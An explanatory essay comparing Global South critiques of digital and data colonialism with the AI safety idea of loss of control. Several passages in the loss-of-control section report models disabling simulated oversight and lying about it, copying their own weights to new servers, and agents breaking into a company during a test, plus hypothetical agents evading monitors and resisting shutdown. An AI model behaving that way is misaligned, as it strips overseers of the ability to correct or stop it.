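# Digital colonialism and loss of control over AI: what critics from the Global South say and leave unsaid

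## What do "digital colonialism" and "loss of control" mean?

Digital colonialism is a name for the power that a few technology firms, most of them American, hold over poorer countries through software, data centres and platforms that those countries use but do not own. Loss of control is a term from AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that people either cannot regain control or would have to make extreme sacrifices to do so. When critics of digital colonialism say that people have lost control of AI, they usually mean that a foreign company controls it, whereas safety researchers mean that nobody does.

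The critics write mostly about the Global South, the formerly colonised and poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia. The grouping is more political than geographical, and some authors prefer to call it the "majority world".

### Data colonialism, digital colonialism, coloniality

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that firms which appropriate human life in the form of data are continuing the colonial seizure of land and resources. They call this data colonialism. Their 2018 article *Data Colonialism* describes it as a combination of colonialism's "predatory extractive practices" with the quantifying methods of computing. They mean the term literally, and Couldry calls it "not just a metaphor but a new stage in the evolution of colonialism" in *Are we giving away too much online?* (2024), a London School of Economics magazine piece.

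Kwet's *Digital colonialism*, an essay on American technology firms, defines digital colonialism as one power's use of digital technology to dominate the politics, economy and social life of another country or territory. He argues that this domination works through ownership of infrastructure, software and platforms, and that it leaves a country dependent on foreign firms for computing power, AI models, money or expertise that it cannot easily replace.

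Coloniality, the older and more general idea, refers to the hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, trace it to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. *Colonialismo digital*, a July 2026 review of the academic literature by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, takes its wording from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who writes of patterns of power that arose from colonialism and still shape culture, work and knowledge long after the colonial administrators have left.

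A few cases show how the terms differ. When an American delivery app logs every turn and pause of a courier in New York, no country dominates another, but Couldry and Mejias would still count the courier's data among the things seized. In an interview with Anna D'Alton, they cite Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of mostly immigrant couriers in the city, as an example of resistance. South African schools are a case of digital colonialism. When Kwet wrote, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments, and on his definition this dependence would be a problem even if the software collected no data. Coloniality can occur without a foreign firm, as it would if a local company built a hiring tool on local servers that ranked applicants by how British their English sounds. Shakir Mohamed, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues call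 this kind of thing "algorithmic coloniality", meaning that algorithms reproduce colonial structures of power.

These authors disagree with one another. Couldry and Mejias complain that Kwet says little about coloniality in the production of knowledge, and that his whole account could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism in a neo-colonial setting. They also note that he concentrates on American firms and largely leaves out Chinese ones. Kwet argues that American firms lead in most kinds of digital product outside the United States and China, so it is misleading to present the two countries as equal contenders. Other writers doubt the vocabulary itself. *Digital Bandung*, an essay in The Ideas Letter on recent books about digital empires, argues that "empire" works as a rallying cry but does little to explain how technology firms exercise power.

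García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo read 51 academic publications on digital colonialism and found three uses of the term. Some authors draw a loose parallel between mining and data collection, some describe a new colonial order centred on the large technology firms, and some see present digital domination as a direct continuation of historical colonial rule. The reviewers would reserve "colonialism" for the third use, and suggest "data extractivism" for the first and "digital coloniality" for the second. The distinction matters because an author who means colonialism literally can try to apply the remedies of decolonisation, such as national ownership, while an author who uses it as a metaphor cannot simply carry them over.

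They also do not all write from the Global South. Couldry works at the London School of Economics (LSE), and Mejias, whom LSE describes as a Mexican/US author, works at the State University of New York at Oswego. Kwet has ties to both North and South. Bot Populi's author page, *Michael Kwet*, lists a doctorate from Rhodes University in South Africa, a fellowship at the University of Johannesburg and a visiting fellowship at Yale Law School. Of the 51 publications in the Spanish review, 36 had a first author at an institution in the Global North, including 13 in the United States and 10 in Britain. South Africa had four, the most of any Southern country. The reviewers read only English and Spanish, so they will have missed Brazilian work in Portuguese and West African work in French, and the true imbalance may be smaller. People also developed the idea outside academic journals, and Nothias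 (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, credits digital rights activists from the Global South with an active part. Where authors work does not determine whether their arguments are true, but it matters when someone presents Couldry and Mejias as the view from the South.

### Loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control, and experts from many countries reviewed the definition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and in particular frontier AI, the most capable such systems at a given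 time. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Several of these are among the colonialism critics' main concerns, so a reader who knows only the newer edition could easily think that these critics and people who worry about loss of control have nothing to discuss.

In a loss of control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. "Control" here means the ability to influence a system's behaviour as one wishes, including by correcting or halting it. The word "anyone" matters when comparing this definition with the colonial literature. If a ministry in Accra cannot switch off a system but the vendor in California can, the ministry depends on the vendor, but loss of control in this sense has not yet occurred.

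Loss of control would require three conditions, according to Bengio and colleagues. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as making long plans, deceiving the people who monitor them and copying themselves to other computers. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities in ways that undermine control. Finally, people would have to deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage, for instance inside a power grid or a bank. Laboratory studies have found partial versions of the capabilities. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers gave a model what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the model copied them to new servers.

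The authors concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. That judgement predates July 2026, when, according to the testing organisation METR, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

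People could lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. In a sudden case, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision) might, within days, spread to servers its operators don't know about and resist shutdown. In a gradual case, an agent might draft a government's payment orders one year and approve them the next. After ten years, officials could not remove it without stopping the payments. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, forecasts that a gradual loss is more likely than a sudden one. IST's *Q&A* (2026) applies Hemingway's line about bankruptcy, "Gradually, and then suddenly," to loss of control.

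Bengio and colleagues accept that scenarios differ in speed, but their main distinction is between active and passive loss of control. In an active case, the AI system's own behaviour undermines control, for example by evading its monitors. In a passive case, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they can no longer direct what happens. Active loss could still be slow, if a system evaded its overseers one small step at a time. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind, which makes their work less useful here, because passive loss is the closest they come to what the colonialism critics call dependence. The two still differ, because passive loss comes from over-reliance on machines, which would exist even if the people relying on the machines owned them.

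Misuse is also different from loss of control. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters is in control of it, and the harm comes from the system doing what the fraudster wants. Bengio and colleagues file misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Developers of open-weight models cannot recall the weights once they have published them for anyone to download, but this isn't loss of control either, because each person who runs a copy can ordinarily still stop it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that misuse could cause loss of control if someone deliberately built or instructed an AI system to escape human control.

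Most worries about active loss of control concern misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In the standard example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of the coin, but the two goals had produced identical behaviour during training. Nobody lost control of this agent, but people could lose control of a far more capable system that learned the wrong goal in the same way and could hide what it was doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal.

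Bengio and colleagues say that misalignment may be relative to the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A system that does exactly what its Californian developer wants can therefore be misaligned from the point of view of a community in Kenya. Critics of digital colonialism could use the safety researchers' term unchanged and argue only about whose intentions should count.

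### Sovereignty and human control

AI sovereignty is the power of a state or a people to decide which AI systems operate in its territory, on what terms and under whose law. Human control is the ability of people of any nationality to direct, correct and stop an AI system. A state could have sovereignty without human control if it trained its own model in its own data centre, under its own law, and then found that its engineers could not reliably stop the model once it was running. If a state instead rented a model that stopped whenever the foreign firm's staff told it to, humans would control the model but the state would have no say. Brazil's recent efforts to keep data and build data centres at home, which The Ideas Letter cites as a case of "digital sovereignty", change who owns the machines and whose law applies to them, but do not determine whether anyone can stop the AI systems that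 run on them.

### Four attitudes to loss of control

A critic of digital colonialism can take four attitudes to loss of control: silence, dismissal, redefinition and adoption. For example, a critic might write about a deal in which the electricity company of a country in the Global South lets an American firm's AI agent run its grid.

She may write about the price, the data that will leave the country and the engineers who will lose their jobs without mentioning whether the agent could escape control. Such silence is weak evidence of an author's views. Someone writing about school software in 2019 had little reason to discuss AI agents, and an author who doesn't mention the risk may agree with the safety researchers, disagree with them or never have come across them.

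Dismissal is a stated position, and it often takes the form of the distraction argument, which is that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes. Our critic would say that a minister who is worrying about rogue agents is not worrying about electricity bills. Because this is a claim about attention, she could make it while believing that loss of control is possible, and evidence that it is possible would not by itself refute her.

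If she redefines loss of control, she is saying that the country lost control of its grid on the day it signed the contract. Couldry makes a similar point in the LSE piece when he warns of a universe "governed by corporations rather than ourselves", although he was not discussing the safety researchers' term. This usage is legitimate, but in her example somebody in California can still stop the agent. Control has moved to someone else rather than disappeared, so an argument about one situation will not automatically apply to the other. Safety researchers also define the term in different ways. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that some of them implicitly include failures already happening in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced AI. A critic who says that loss of control is already here may simply be using a broader definition.

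Finally, she may adopt the problem as Bengio and his colleagues define it. She then also complains that if the agent stops obeying the firm in California, the lights go out in her country, where nobody had a say in how thoroughly the firm should test it. She can keep her complaints about the price, the data and the jobs.

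## How do theories of data and digital colonialism explain the power of technology firms?

Couldry and Mejias think technology firms are powerful because they can record almost anything people do and profit from the record. Kwet thinks the firms are powerful because they own the software, machines and cables that people have to use. A company like Google fits both explanations. Kwet disagrees with Couldry and Mejias about who counts as coloniser and colonised, and about what a government could do in response.

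### Couldry and Mejias: life as raw material

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Couldry and Mejias use "data" narrowly to mean information that has passed from someone's life into a system that a company runs for profit. They count a shopping list typed into Google's Keep app as data, but not the same list written on a scrap of paper.

Couldry and Mejias argue that firms start by treating human life as a free resource, just as colonisers treated land and people as raw material, available to exploit without resistance. They cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares this attitude with *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that inhabited land belonged to nobody and was therefore free to take.

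A firm then has to get people to live part of their lives where it can record them. The book's example is the novelist Sally Rooney, who kept fainting because she forgot to drink water, and who wrote that she had handed over one of her body's basic functions to a piece of software. In an LSE blog post, Couldry and Mejias call the places where this happens "data territories", meaning spaces whose owner automatically captures whatever people do there and has exclusive control of the resulting data. Social media platforms are the most familiar examples.

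Capture becomes routine through "data relations", their name for ways of using digital tools to deal with other people and the world. If a school moves its homework onto a platform, pupils can't hand in essays and teachers can't mark them without producing data, so nobody has to force them to produce it or even ask them again.

Firms make money by combining records that are worth nothing on their own. An insurer would learn very little from a record of one glass of water, but the drinking, sleeping and exercise records of a million people might help it set premiums. Couldry and Mejias count social media companies among these firms, along with makers of smart fridges, data brokers such as Acxiom, and businesses like Uber that could not run without such data. They trace the method to logistics, where companies were using databases to manage supply chains long before Facebook existed.

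They think the range of activities that firms can profit from is new. Industrial capitalism made its money mainly from people's work. Now someone chatting with a friend also supplies an input, without knowing that she is producing anything. They expect data to prepare the way for a further stage of capitalism, just as the profits of colonialism helped to create industrial capitalism, but they say this stage is too new to name.

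*Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024) divides the same story into four stages: explore, expand, exploit, exterminate. These words also name a genre of strategy game in which players build empires. A hypothetical mapping company would explore a city by driving camera cars through it, expand by getting phone makers to install its app, and exploit what it had learned by selling advertisements to restaurants. "Exterminate" is harder to match because nobody dies, although a taxi driver who spent years learning the streets may find that his knowledge has become worthless. On a podcast about the book, Mejias and Couldry connected the word with ChatGPT, which they said was changing what counts as knowledge and expertise without anyone asking teachers or parents what they want.

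Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that what technology firms do is a long way from conquest. They argue that the function of colonialism was to acquire resources on a vast scale and make the dispossession seem natural, and that other methods can serve the same function. They add that colonisers came to replace physical violence with other means, such as law and supposedly scientific data collection. This oversimplifies the history, since Britain was still running detention camps in Kenya in the 1950s, but censuses and land registers did help colonisers rule.

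### Kwet: owning the machinery

Kwet set out his theory in a 2019 article in *Race and Class*, using South Africa as his case study. He argues that control of software, hardware and network connections lets American multinationals extract resources through surveillance and rent. Rent here means money a firm can charge because it owns something others need.

Kwet explains in his later essay how each layer came under private control. Programmers shared code freely until the US Congress began to strengthen software copyright in the 1970s and 1980s. The free software movement resisted with licences that let anyone use, study, change and share a program. When Peru's government tried to move to free software, Microsoft scorned the plan. Kwet says the company also tried to keep the free operating system GNU/Linux out of African ministries and schools.

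Cloud computing then made those licences much less useful. A government may have the right to change a program, but if the program runs on Amazon's computers, Amazon controls what it does. Google and Facebook also own or lease strands of some undersea cables. Many people in the South have cheap phones and little data, and for them Facebook is more or less the internet.

Firms that own clouds also use the data that passes through them to train AI systems. Better systems attract more users, who bring more data for training. Kwet compares this with the colonial trade in which Europe took raw materials and sold back manufactured goods. India, for example, exported cotton and imported cloth. In his view, Southern countries now export data and import AI services.

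In South Africa, the dependence starts in schools. Microsoft trains teachers there to use its products, and it gave Windows tablets to the University of Venda. Pupils who grow up with its software may prefer it if they later become programmers. The company also proposed that the education department collect data on its users, starting at school and continuing into adulthood for those who kept their Office accounts.

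Kwet's account explains better than Couldry and Mejias's why a customer can't leave, but it is weaker where he treats a large market share as domination. In an opinion piece, *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South*, Kwet (2019) complains that Google and Facebook dominate South African online advertising and that Netflix is taking subscribers from local television. His theory needs cases more like a school whose teachers, files and donated tablets all depend on Windows, because leaving Windows would be much harder for that school than cancelling Netflix is for a viewer.

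### Who colonises whom?

Couldry and Mejias say that data colonialism can happen wherever people live, although it does the most damage where it meets the legacy of the older colonialism. They see two centres of power, the West and China, so under their theory Tencent, the owner of WeChat, can colonise people in Shanghai. Kwet, by contrast, sees the United States as the coloniser and the countries of the Global South as the colonised.

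The argument about China is largely about facts. Kwet grants that Chinese firms sell many of the world's surveillance cameras. To measure the American lead, he relies on the economist Sean Starrs, who studied the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. American firms took 76 percent of the profits in software and IT services and 63 percent in technology hardware, while Chinese firms took 10 percent and 6 percent. These figures include profits earned at home, so we can't infer from them which country's firms dominate in Kenya. Couldry and Mejias also leave a gap here, since they admitted in 2021 that research on China's efforts in Africa was still to come.

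Whether an American can be a victim depends on the definition, so market figures can't settle it. Some critics object to the worldwide scope of data colonialism. Calzati, for example, called the general theory a colonising move that flattens local differences. Couldry and Mejias reply that businesses and governments are pushing data collection almost everywhere, and that saying so doesn't assume it works out the same way in each place. Their reply seems right, though limited.

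The historian Quinn Slobodian raises a more damaging objection in The Ideas Letter. More than half of Americans, he notes, have a financial stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions or mutual funds, and he finds it hard to think of a parallel in the history of empires. A retired teacher in Ohio who gives Google her data gets a little of its value back through her pension, while a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares gets nothing back that way. Slobodian meant this as a criticism of empire talk in general, but it weakens the claim that everyone is colonised much more than it weakens Kwet's argument.

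The disagreement has practical consequences. A state-owned data centre would remove the foreign owner Kwet objects to, but Couldry and Mejias would still want to know what the state was doing with the data. They warn that "technological sovereignty" can be as much of a threat as data colonialism when it turns into nationalism, citing Russia and Iran. They propose a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, whose supporters would boycott extractive products, press governments to stop buying from the large firms, and reclaim data for the people who produced it.

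### A chatbot for a ministry

Suppose Malawi's ministry of agriculture buys a chatbot from an American firm, and farmers use it on their phones to ask about pests, prices and loans. Couldry and Mejias mention real deals of this kind in Latin America, where large American firms have offered machine learning expertise to help rework welfare systems.

Money leaves the country as subscription fees. The farmers' questions also go abroad, along with the corrections that officials make when the chatbot gets something wrong. Together, the questions show which crops are failing, where, and who is in debt. Kwet would add the Southern labour that firms bought earlier, for example from people who label AI training data. Pay for related work can be very low. Kwet reports that a social media moderator in India could make as little as $3,500 a year, even after a rise from $1,400.

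Some of the chatbot's answers will save a farmer's harvest. The firm also decides the price, which languages the chatbot works well in and which topics it excludes. Farmers may get out of the habit of asking anyone else. In *Predatory AI*, a book that Polity has announced for November 2026, Couldry warns against this sort of "cognitive dependence" on business products.

Couldry and Mejias would focus on what happens to the questions farmers ask the chatbot. Farmers used to ask a neighbour or a field officer, and nobody made money from the conversation. A Danish ministry with the same chatbot would have the same problem, and so would Malawi if it bought from a Chinese firm. Kwet would look at who owns the servers. In three years, the field officers may have retired, the ministry's records will be in the vendor's format, and the vendor will be free to raise the price.

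The two theories describe different harms, and a government could easily fix one without fixing the other. If the contract barred the firm from keeping or reusing the questions, most of what Couldry and Mejias object to would disappear, but Kwet's complaint would remain, because the ministry still couldn't run the service without the firm. If the ministry instead downloaded a free model, ran it on its own machines in Lilongwe and sold the logs to a local bank, Kwet would have little left to object to, apart perhaps from the imported chips. But the farmers' lives would still be raw material, as Couldry and Mejias put it, and a bank that knew whose maize had failed could refuse them credit.

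### Hao on "data rich" countries

In *Data Rich*, Hao (2026) argues that a government with little money or computing power should not advertise the data it does have. Karen Hao, an American journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI and the AI industry, gave the interview for a series that the AI Now Institute and two partners published before the 2026 AI summit in India.

Hao thinks that calling a country "data rich" invites outsiders to extract its data, even though the label suggests that the country could sell the data, like oil, to escape poverty. In her account, the country hands over data, and usually minerals and labour as well. Foreign firms use these to build products, which the country's own people then pay for. She credits the point to Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand. They say that colonisers took Māori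 land and tried to sell it back, and that companies are now doing the same with Māori data.

She doesn't blame the governments. Colonialism deprived them of the growth that would have given them capital, she says, so people, minerals and data are the easiest things to offer in exchange for a say. But she thinks this exchange gives richer countries still more power to set the agenda. She is also suspicious when firms justify their power as a civilising mission and as protection against rogue AI in the wrong hands.

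Data differs from oil in a way that helps her case. An oil exporter can stop selling, and the buyer will eventually run out, but a ministry that has handed over twenty years of clinic records can't take them back, and the buyer may never need to ask for them again. If Couldry and Mejias are right that records become valuable only in combination, most of the value will also arise after the sale, when the buyer combines them. A country might do better with data that nobody else has, such as recordings of a rare language, if it licensed them carefully.

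Te Hiku has recordings of decades of broadcasts in te reo Māori, and it decided not to give them to large technology firms. Instead, it built its own speech recognition tool to transcribe them, consulting the community throughout. Hao wants other countries to build small, specialised systems like this one rather than copy Silicon Valley. She also credits two African organisations, Masakhane and Deep Learning Indaba, with designing AI by and for Africans.

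This is a good way to transcribe an archive, but it is less clear that it would work for the ministry in Malawi, where farmers might ask about armyworm in one message and a loan agreement in the next. A small model could identify the armyworm from a photograph. A country that refused large models would have to go without anything only large models can do, and Hao does not say how much it would lose.

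### Is it really colonialism?

It seems odd to call data collection a grab because, unlike taking a family's field, copying data doesn't deprive anyone of the original. A farmer who tells a chatbot about her maize still knows everything she knew before.

In Couldry and Mejias's work, the closest thing to an answer is the idea of a data territory. The farmer keeps her one fact, but only the firm can see a million farmers' facts together, and it can use them in ways that hurt her. *Between Knowledge and Value*, an E-International Relations essay on AI and dispossession, takes a better answer from the theorist Robert Nichols. He argues that dispossession can turn a thing into property in the act of transferring it, so the farmer need not have owned her data beforehand. The firm wrongs her by turning the data into property that it owns.

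This objection is less of a problem for Kwet, because copying is central to his own complaint. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so people hoped free software would greatly help poorer countries, and he objects that copyright and the cloud hindered this. Data is still not much like land. People whom colonisers drove off their land often went hungry, whereas a chatbot's users lose mostly bargaining power, and perhaps money later on.

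Users also agree to the terms, and many like what they get. Couldry and Mejias compare clicking "accept" with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud to people who understood no Spanish, ordering them to submit to Spain and the Church or face enslavement. Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter, thinks the analogy with colonialism is strained, because people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas app users often need a third party to tell them that anything is wrong. He adds that the pleasures of digital life are real, and asks what critics will do if people don't want to be liberated.

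Couldry and Mejias reply that people deal with one service at a time, while firms hide the larger pattern behind words like "convenience". They can also point out that people may benefit from a system that exploits them. Indigenous activists in Canada used social media to build support for their Idle No More campaign, and one of them, the Nishnaabeg writer Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, later observed that every post had made money for the largest corporations in the world. Kwet replies that poor people often have no real choice, because they depend on a school or a company for a device and use whatever software comes on it.

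How much consent matters depends on who gave it. A minister who signs a three-year contract with lawyers at her side has consented, as nobody did to the *Requerimiento*, but the farmers whose questions she is trading away have not consented. It proves very little that some people benefit, since some people always benefited from empire. Slobodian himself stresses that empires worked through compradors, local middlemen who profited from the trade. An official who buys the chatbot and then takes a job with the vendor would fit his description.

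The objection to the word "colonialism" is harder to answer. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo report that Casilli and Calzati both think loose parallels trivialise colonial history. If the same word covers the silver mines of Potosí and an app that counts glasses of water, people may take what happened at Potosí less seriously. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord make a related objection. They prefer the term "data extractivism" because platforms do not spread by brutal physical violence.

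Couldry and Mejias deny that data relations are a new slavery, and recall that Frederick Douglass complained in the nineteenth century about people who called every bad thing slavery. They do mean "colonialism" literally, but the Spanish reviewers place their 2019 article among the metaphorical uses of the term, because the pair argue in it that firms take data in the same way that colonisers took land.

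Defining colonialism by its function makes the term too broad. English landlords who enclosed common land in the eighteenth century took a resource on a large scale and made the taking seem natural, yet few people would call that colonialism. Couldry and Mejias narrow the definition by adding that a colonial power presents its own view of the world as universal reason, but this still does not require one people to rule another. The essay on dispossession similarly objects that colonialism was never a single act of appropriation, and that colonies were also places where rulers tried out techniques of government.

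This objection applies less to Kwet, because his definition still involves one country dominating another. He can also point to force, since police vehicles in Cape Town and Durban carry facial recognition cameras that are part of a Microsoft system. But his comparison fails because a colony could not turn its ruler away, while Kwet himself notes that Facebook had to cancel Free Basics, its offer of free access to a limited set of websites, in India. Microsoft disparaged Peru's plans for free software but did not use military force to stop them. Kwet thinks that owning the infrastructure can keep a country dependent without such force, and he may well be right about a small state with no cloud industry of its own. But "dependence" already describes that situation, and a critic who uses that word doesn't first have to defend a comparison with sixteenth-century colonialism.

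## What do African, Latin American and South Asian scholars say about dependence on foreign AI firms?

Scholars in all three regions say that foreign technology firms take more from their countries than they give back, but disagree about what dependence consists of. African writers mostly describe imported products that displace local ones. Latin American writers focus more on who decides what counts as knowledge, while South Asian writers often discuss governments that work with the firms.

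### Africa: imported products, exported profits

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, wrote *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) as a doctoral student at University College Dublin. She argues that importing AI from the West denies African developers the chance to build their own and makes African countries rely on software and infrastructure that foreigners run. Like Kwet, she thinks a company can dominate people without force if it owns the channels through which they talk, borrow and pay.

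Her main statistic is that Nigeria imports 90 percent of the software it uses, while Nigerian programmers mostly write add-ons for foreign packages. She takes the figure from a web page by Knowledge Commons Brasil that argues against digital colonialism. The figure doesn't show whether Nigerians write little software because they import so much, or import so much because local firms lack capital and paying customers.

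Lending apps are better evidence. Branch and Tala, two of the most prominent in Kenya, have their headquarters in California. Apps like these judge borrowers by the data on their phones, such as browsing history and location. Birhane says they damage older ways of borrowing based on local norms and mutual compassion. If a market trader's savings circle breaks up because its members now borrow by phone, she has nowhere else to borrow when the app turns her down.

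Birhane points out that Britain's Vodafone controls 40 percent of Safaricom, the Kenyan phone company behind the payment service M-Pesa, and that wealthy foreign investors hold most of another 25 percent. The Kenyan government owns the remaining 35 percent. If Safaricom had paid out its whole 2019 profit of $620 million in dividends, the government would have received about $217 million. Money leaves Kenya, as Birhane says, but the government's stake gives it a reason to want the company to grow.

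Birhane also worries that imported tools solve the wrong problem. Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond found that mammograms, which work well in rich countries, do not effectively reduce deaths from breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and examination by a clinician work better for them. The study wasn't about AI, but a health ministry there that bought software for reading mammograms would still be relying on an unsuitable test, however accurate the software was. Birhane prefers tools like the one that a Kenyan researcher, Wayua, and her team built to detect disease early in cassava plants.

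Some of Birhane's other examples illustrate well how surveillance may reinforce old hierarchies, but they don't show dependence on Western firms. Vumacam, which runs street cameras in Johannesburg, is a South African company. Birhane reports that its software mostly flags Black people, especially manual labourers, as behaving unusually. Harare's facial recognition technology came from China.

Birhane says she rejects a business model, not AI in general or even AI from the West. She wants African developers to write programs for local communities, governments to enforce safeguards for individual rights, and systems to be designed with the people they are most likely to harm. She doesn't say where the developers would find money or computing power.

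Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, pays more attention to the physical side of the industry. In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), she argues that AI rests on an unequal global system of power and will make it more unequal, in rich countries as well as poor ones. AI runs on data centres, rare minerals and undersea cables, all of which have owners, but *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), the University of Cape Town's account of the book's launch, argues that talk of "the cloud" makes AI sound like something nobody owns.

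She proposes changing the industry's incentives and decentralising the production and use of AI away from wealthy nations. Decentralising production could include ownership or only location. If Microsoft built a data centre in Nairobi, production would move to Kenya but ownership would stay in Washington state. Barrett (2026) is clearer about ownership in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, where she calls for local AI ecosystems that are self-owned and self-controlled.

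Adams works through official bodies. The World Economic Forum says she was a lead drafter of AI policy for the African Union Commission and serves on expert committees for the UN and the Gates Foundation. In her centre's report on its work in 2025 and early 2026, she writes that the future of AI can't be left to those with the most technology.

### Mhlambi and ubuntu

Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who founded the African-language technology company Bhala, says in an interview with Stanford HAI, *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), that large technology firms create "perpetual dependence" on their products. He compares AI with what African leaders called neo-colonialism, in which foreign companies continued to dominate the economy after independence and left African workers with the unskilled jobs. Kwet makes a similar comparison, but with colonial trade.

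He doesn't expect better datasets to help much. Accurate data about an unequal society will still reflect its inequality, and Silicon Valley's investors will still decide which problems AI companies work on. If they fund a tool that detects fraud by welfare claimants, more accurate data about the claimants won't make it find people who are entitled to welfare but don't receive it.

A philosophical argument underlies this economic one. Mhlambi's paper *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) draws on ubuntu, a southern African ethic that holds that people become persons through their relations with others. It argues that Western thinkers took rationality to be the essence of a person, then used it to deny full personhood to women and to the people Europe colonised. Mhlambi thinks that AI developers inherited this standard, and that machines' apparent rationality now hides the discrimination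 they copy from their data.

*Research summary* (Wright, 2020) describes Mhlambi's alternative, which is based on ubuntu. Under ubuntu, people maintain their personhood by how they treat their community. They lose it when they harm human dignity, social harmony or social progress, but they can regain it. Predictive policing fails this test even when its predictions are right, because it treats a person as a set of data points separate from everyone around her. The same objection applies to any company that treats the world's eight billion people as separate individuals to extract data from.

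Mhlambi has also applied the idea to autonomy, a principle in many AI ethics codes. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), he and Simona Tiribelli argue that the usual version of the principle misses harms tied to colonisation. The savings circle illustrates their point, since every member may have freely chosen to install a lending app, but together their choices still leave the trader without the circle.

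Ubuntu would make AI development slower. Mhlambi accepts this, and told David Weinberger in an interview that a process which seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" (summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, 2020). A firm racing its competitors will not slow down voluntarily, so someone would have to force it to.

Other scholars doubt that ubuntu is an adequate basis for AI ethics in Africa. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, objects that a developer who reads "a person is a person through others" still won't know what to build. He adds that ubuntu is southern African rather than pan-African, and that even South Africa left it out of its permanent constitution after mentioning it in the interim one. Of five national AI strategies he read, only Benin's contained anything close to it. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) similarly argues that writers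 praise ubuntu for promoting care and solidarity without showing how it changes the analysis of power.

One of Yilma's tests is too strict. He looks for values that are unique to African communities, but solidarity is no less useful to Kenyans because Danes value it too. His point about vagueness is harder to answer. Suppose a lending app scored the trader by how reliably her friends repay their loans. The app would treat her as part of a community, in keeping with ubuntu, yet Mhlambi would surely object to it. He would need a further principle to explain why, perhaps about who gains from the relationship, and his objection would depend mostly on that principle rather than on ubuntu.

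He also gets the history of fingerprinting wrong. He says it originated in South Africa as a way to monitor the Black population and eventually led to eugenics, and he uses this to show that methods tried out on colonised people later reach everyone else. But British officials in Bengal were using fingerprints decades before South Africa's government did, and Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The Bengal origin supports his general point just as well.

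Mhlambi lists possible remedies without choosing between them. They range from changing a few rules to breaking up the companies to, at the extreme, Africa cutting off large foreign firms and building its own systems. He more clearly favors Masakhane, the African research network that Hao also praises, because its members already make language tools themselves instead of waiting for Google or Microsoft.

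### A word for surveillance

The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola found that she could not explain digital rights to most Kenyans in a language they were comfortable with. In *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time*, a conversation among Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues (2023), she describes her campaign against Huduma Namba, a digital identity scheme that Kenya's government launched in 2019. Everyone over six had 30 days to register, and the government threatened to withhold passports and birth certificates from anyone who didn't. Campaigners wanted to warn people about surveillance, but Kiswahili, the most widely spoken African language, had no word for surveillance.

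Nyabola brought together Kiswahili professors from Kenya and Tanzania to supply the missing words. They derived *udokezi* ("surveillance") from a verb that roughly means "to covet what someone else has", and adapted "algorithm" as *algoridhimu*. She printed 54 such terms on playing cards and gave them away, mainly to young people.

Her complaint is largely about her own government. It required Kenyans to apply for passports and driving licences on English-only websites, although only 12 percent of Kenyans used a personal computer. Poor people therefore had to pay for transport to a cybercafe and for an attendant to fill in the form, and imposing these costs required no action by a foreign firm.

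Kathleen Siminyu worked on Kiswahili for Mozilla's Common Voice project, which collects recordings that anyone may use to train speech recognition. By then the project had 655 hours of Kiswahili, but Siminyu says missionaries had chosen the standard form of the language from among 23 dialects without asking the people who spoke them, and schools still correct native speakers who talk as their families do. A speech tool trained only on standard Kiswahili would favour the same dialect the missionaries did. Siminyu's team worked with linguists to include other dialects, and also tried to recruit more women and older speakers.

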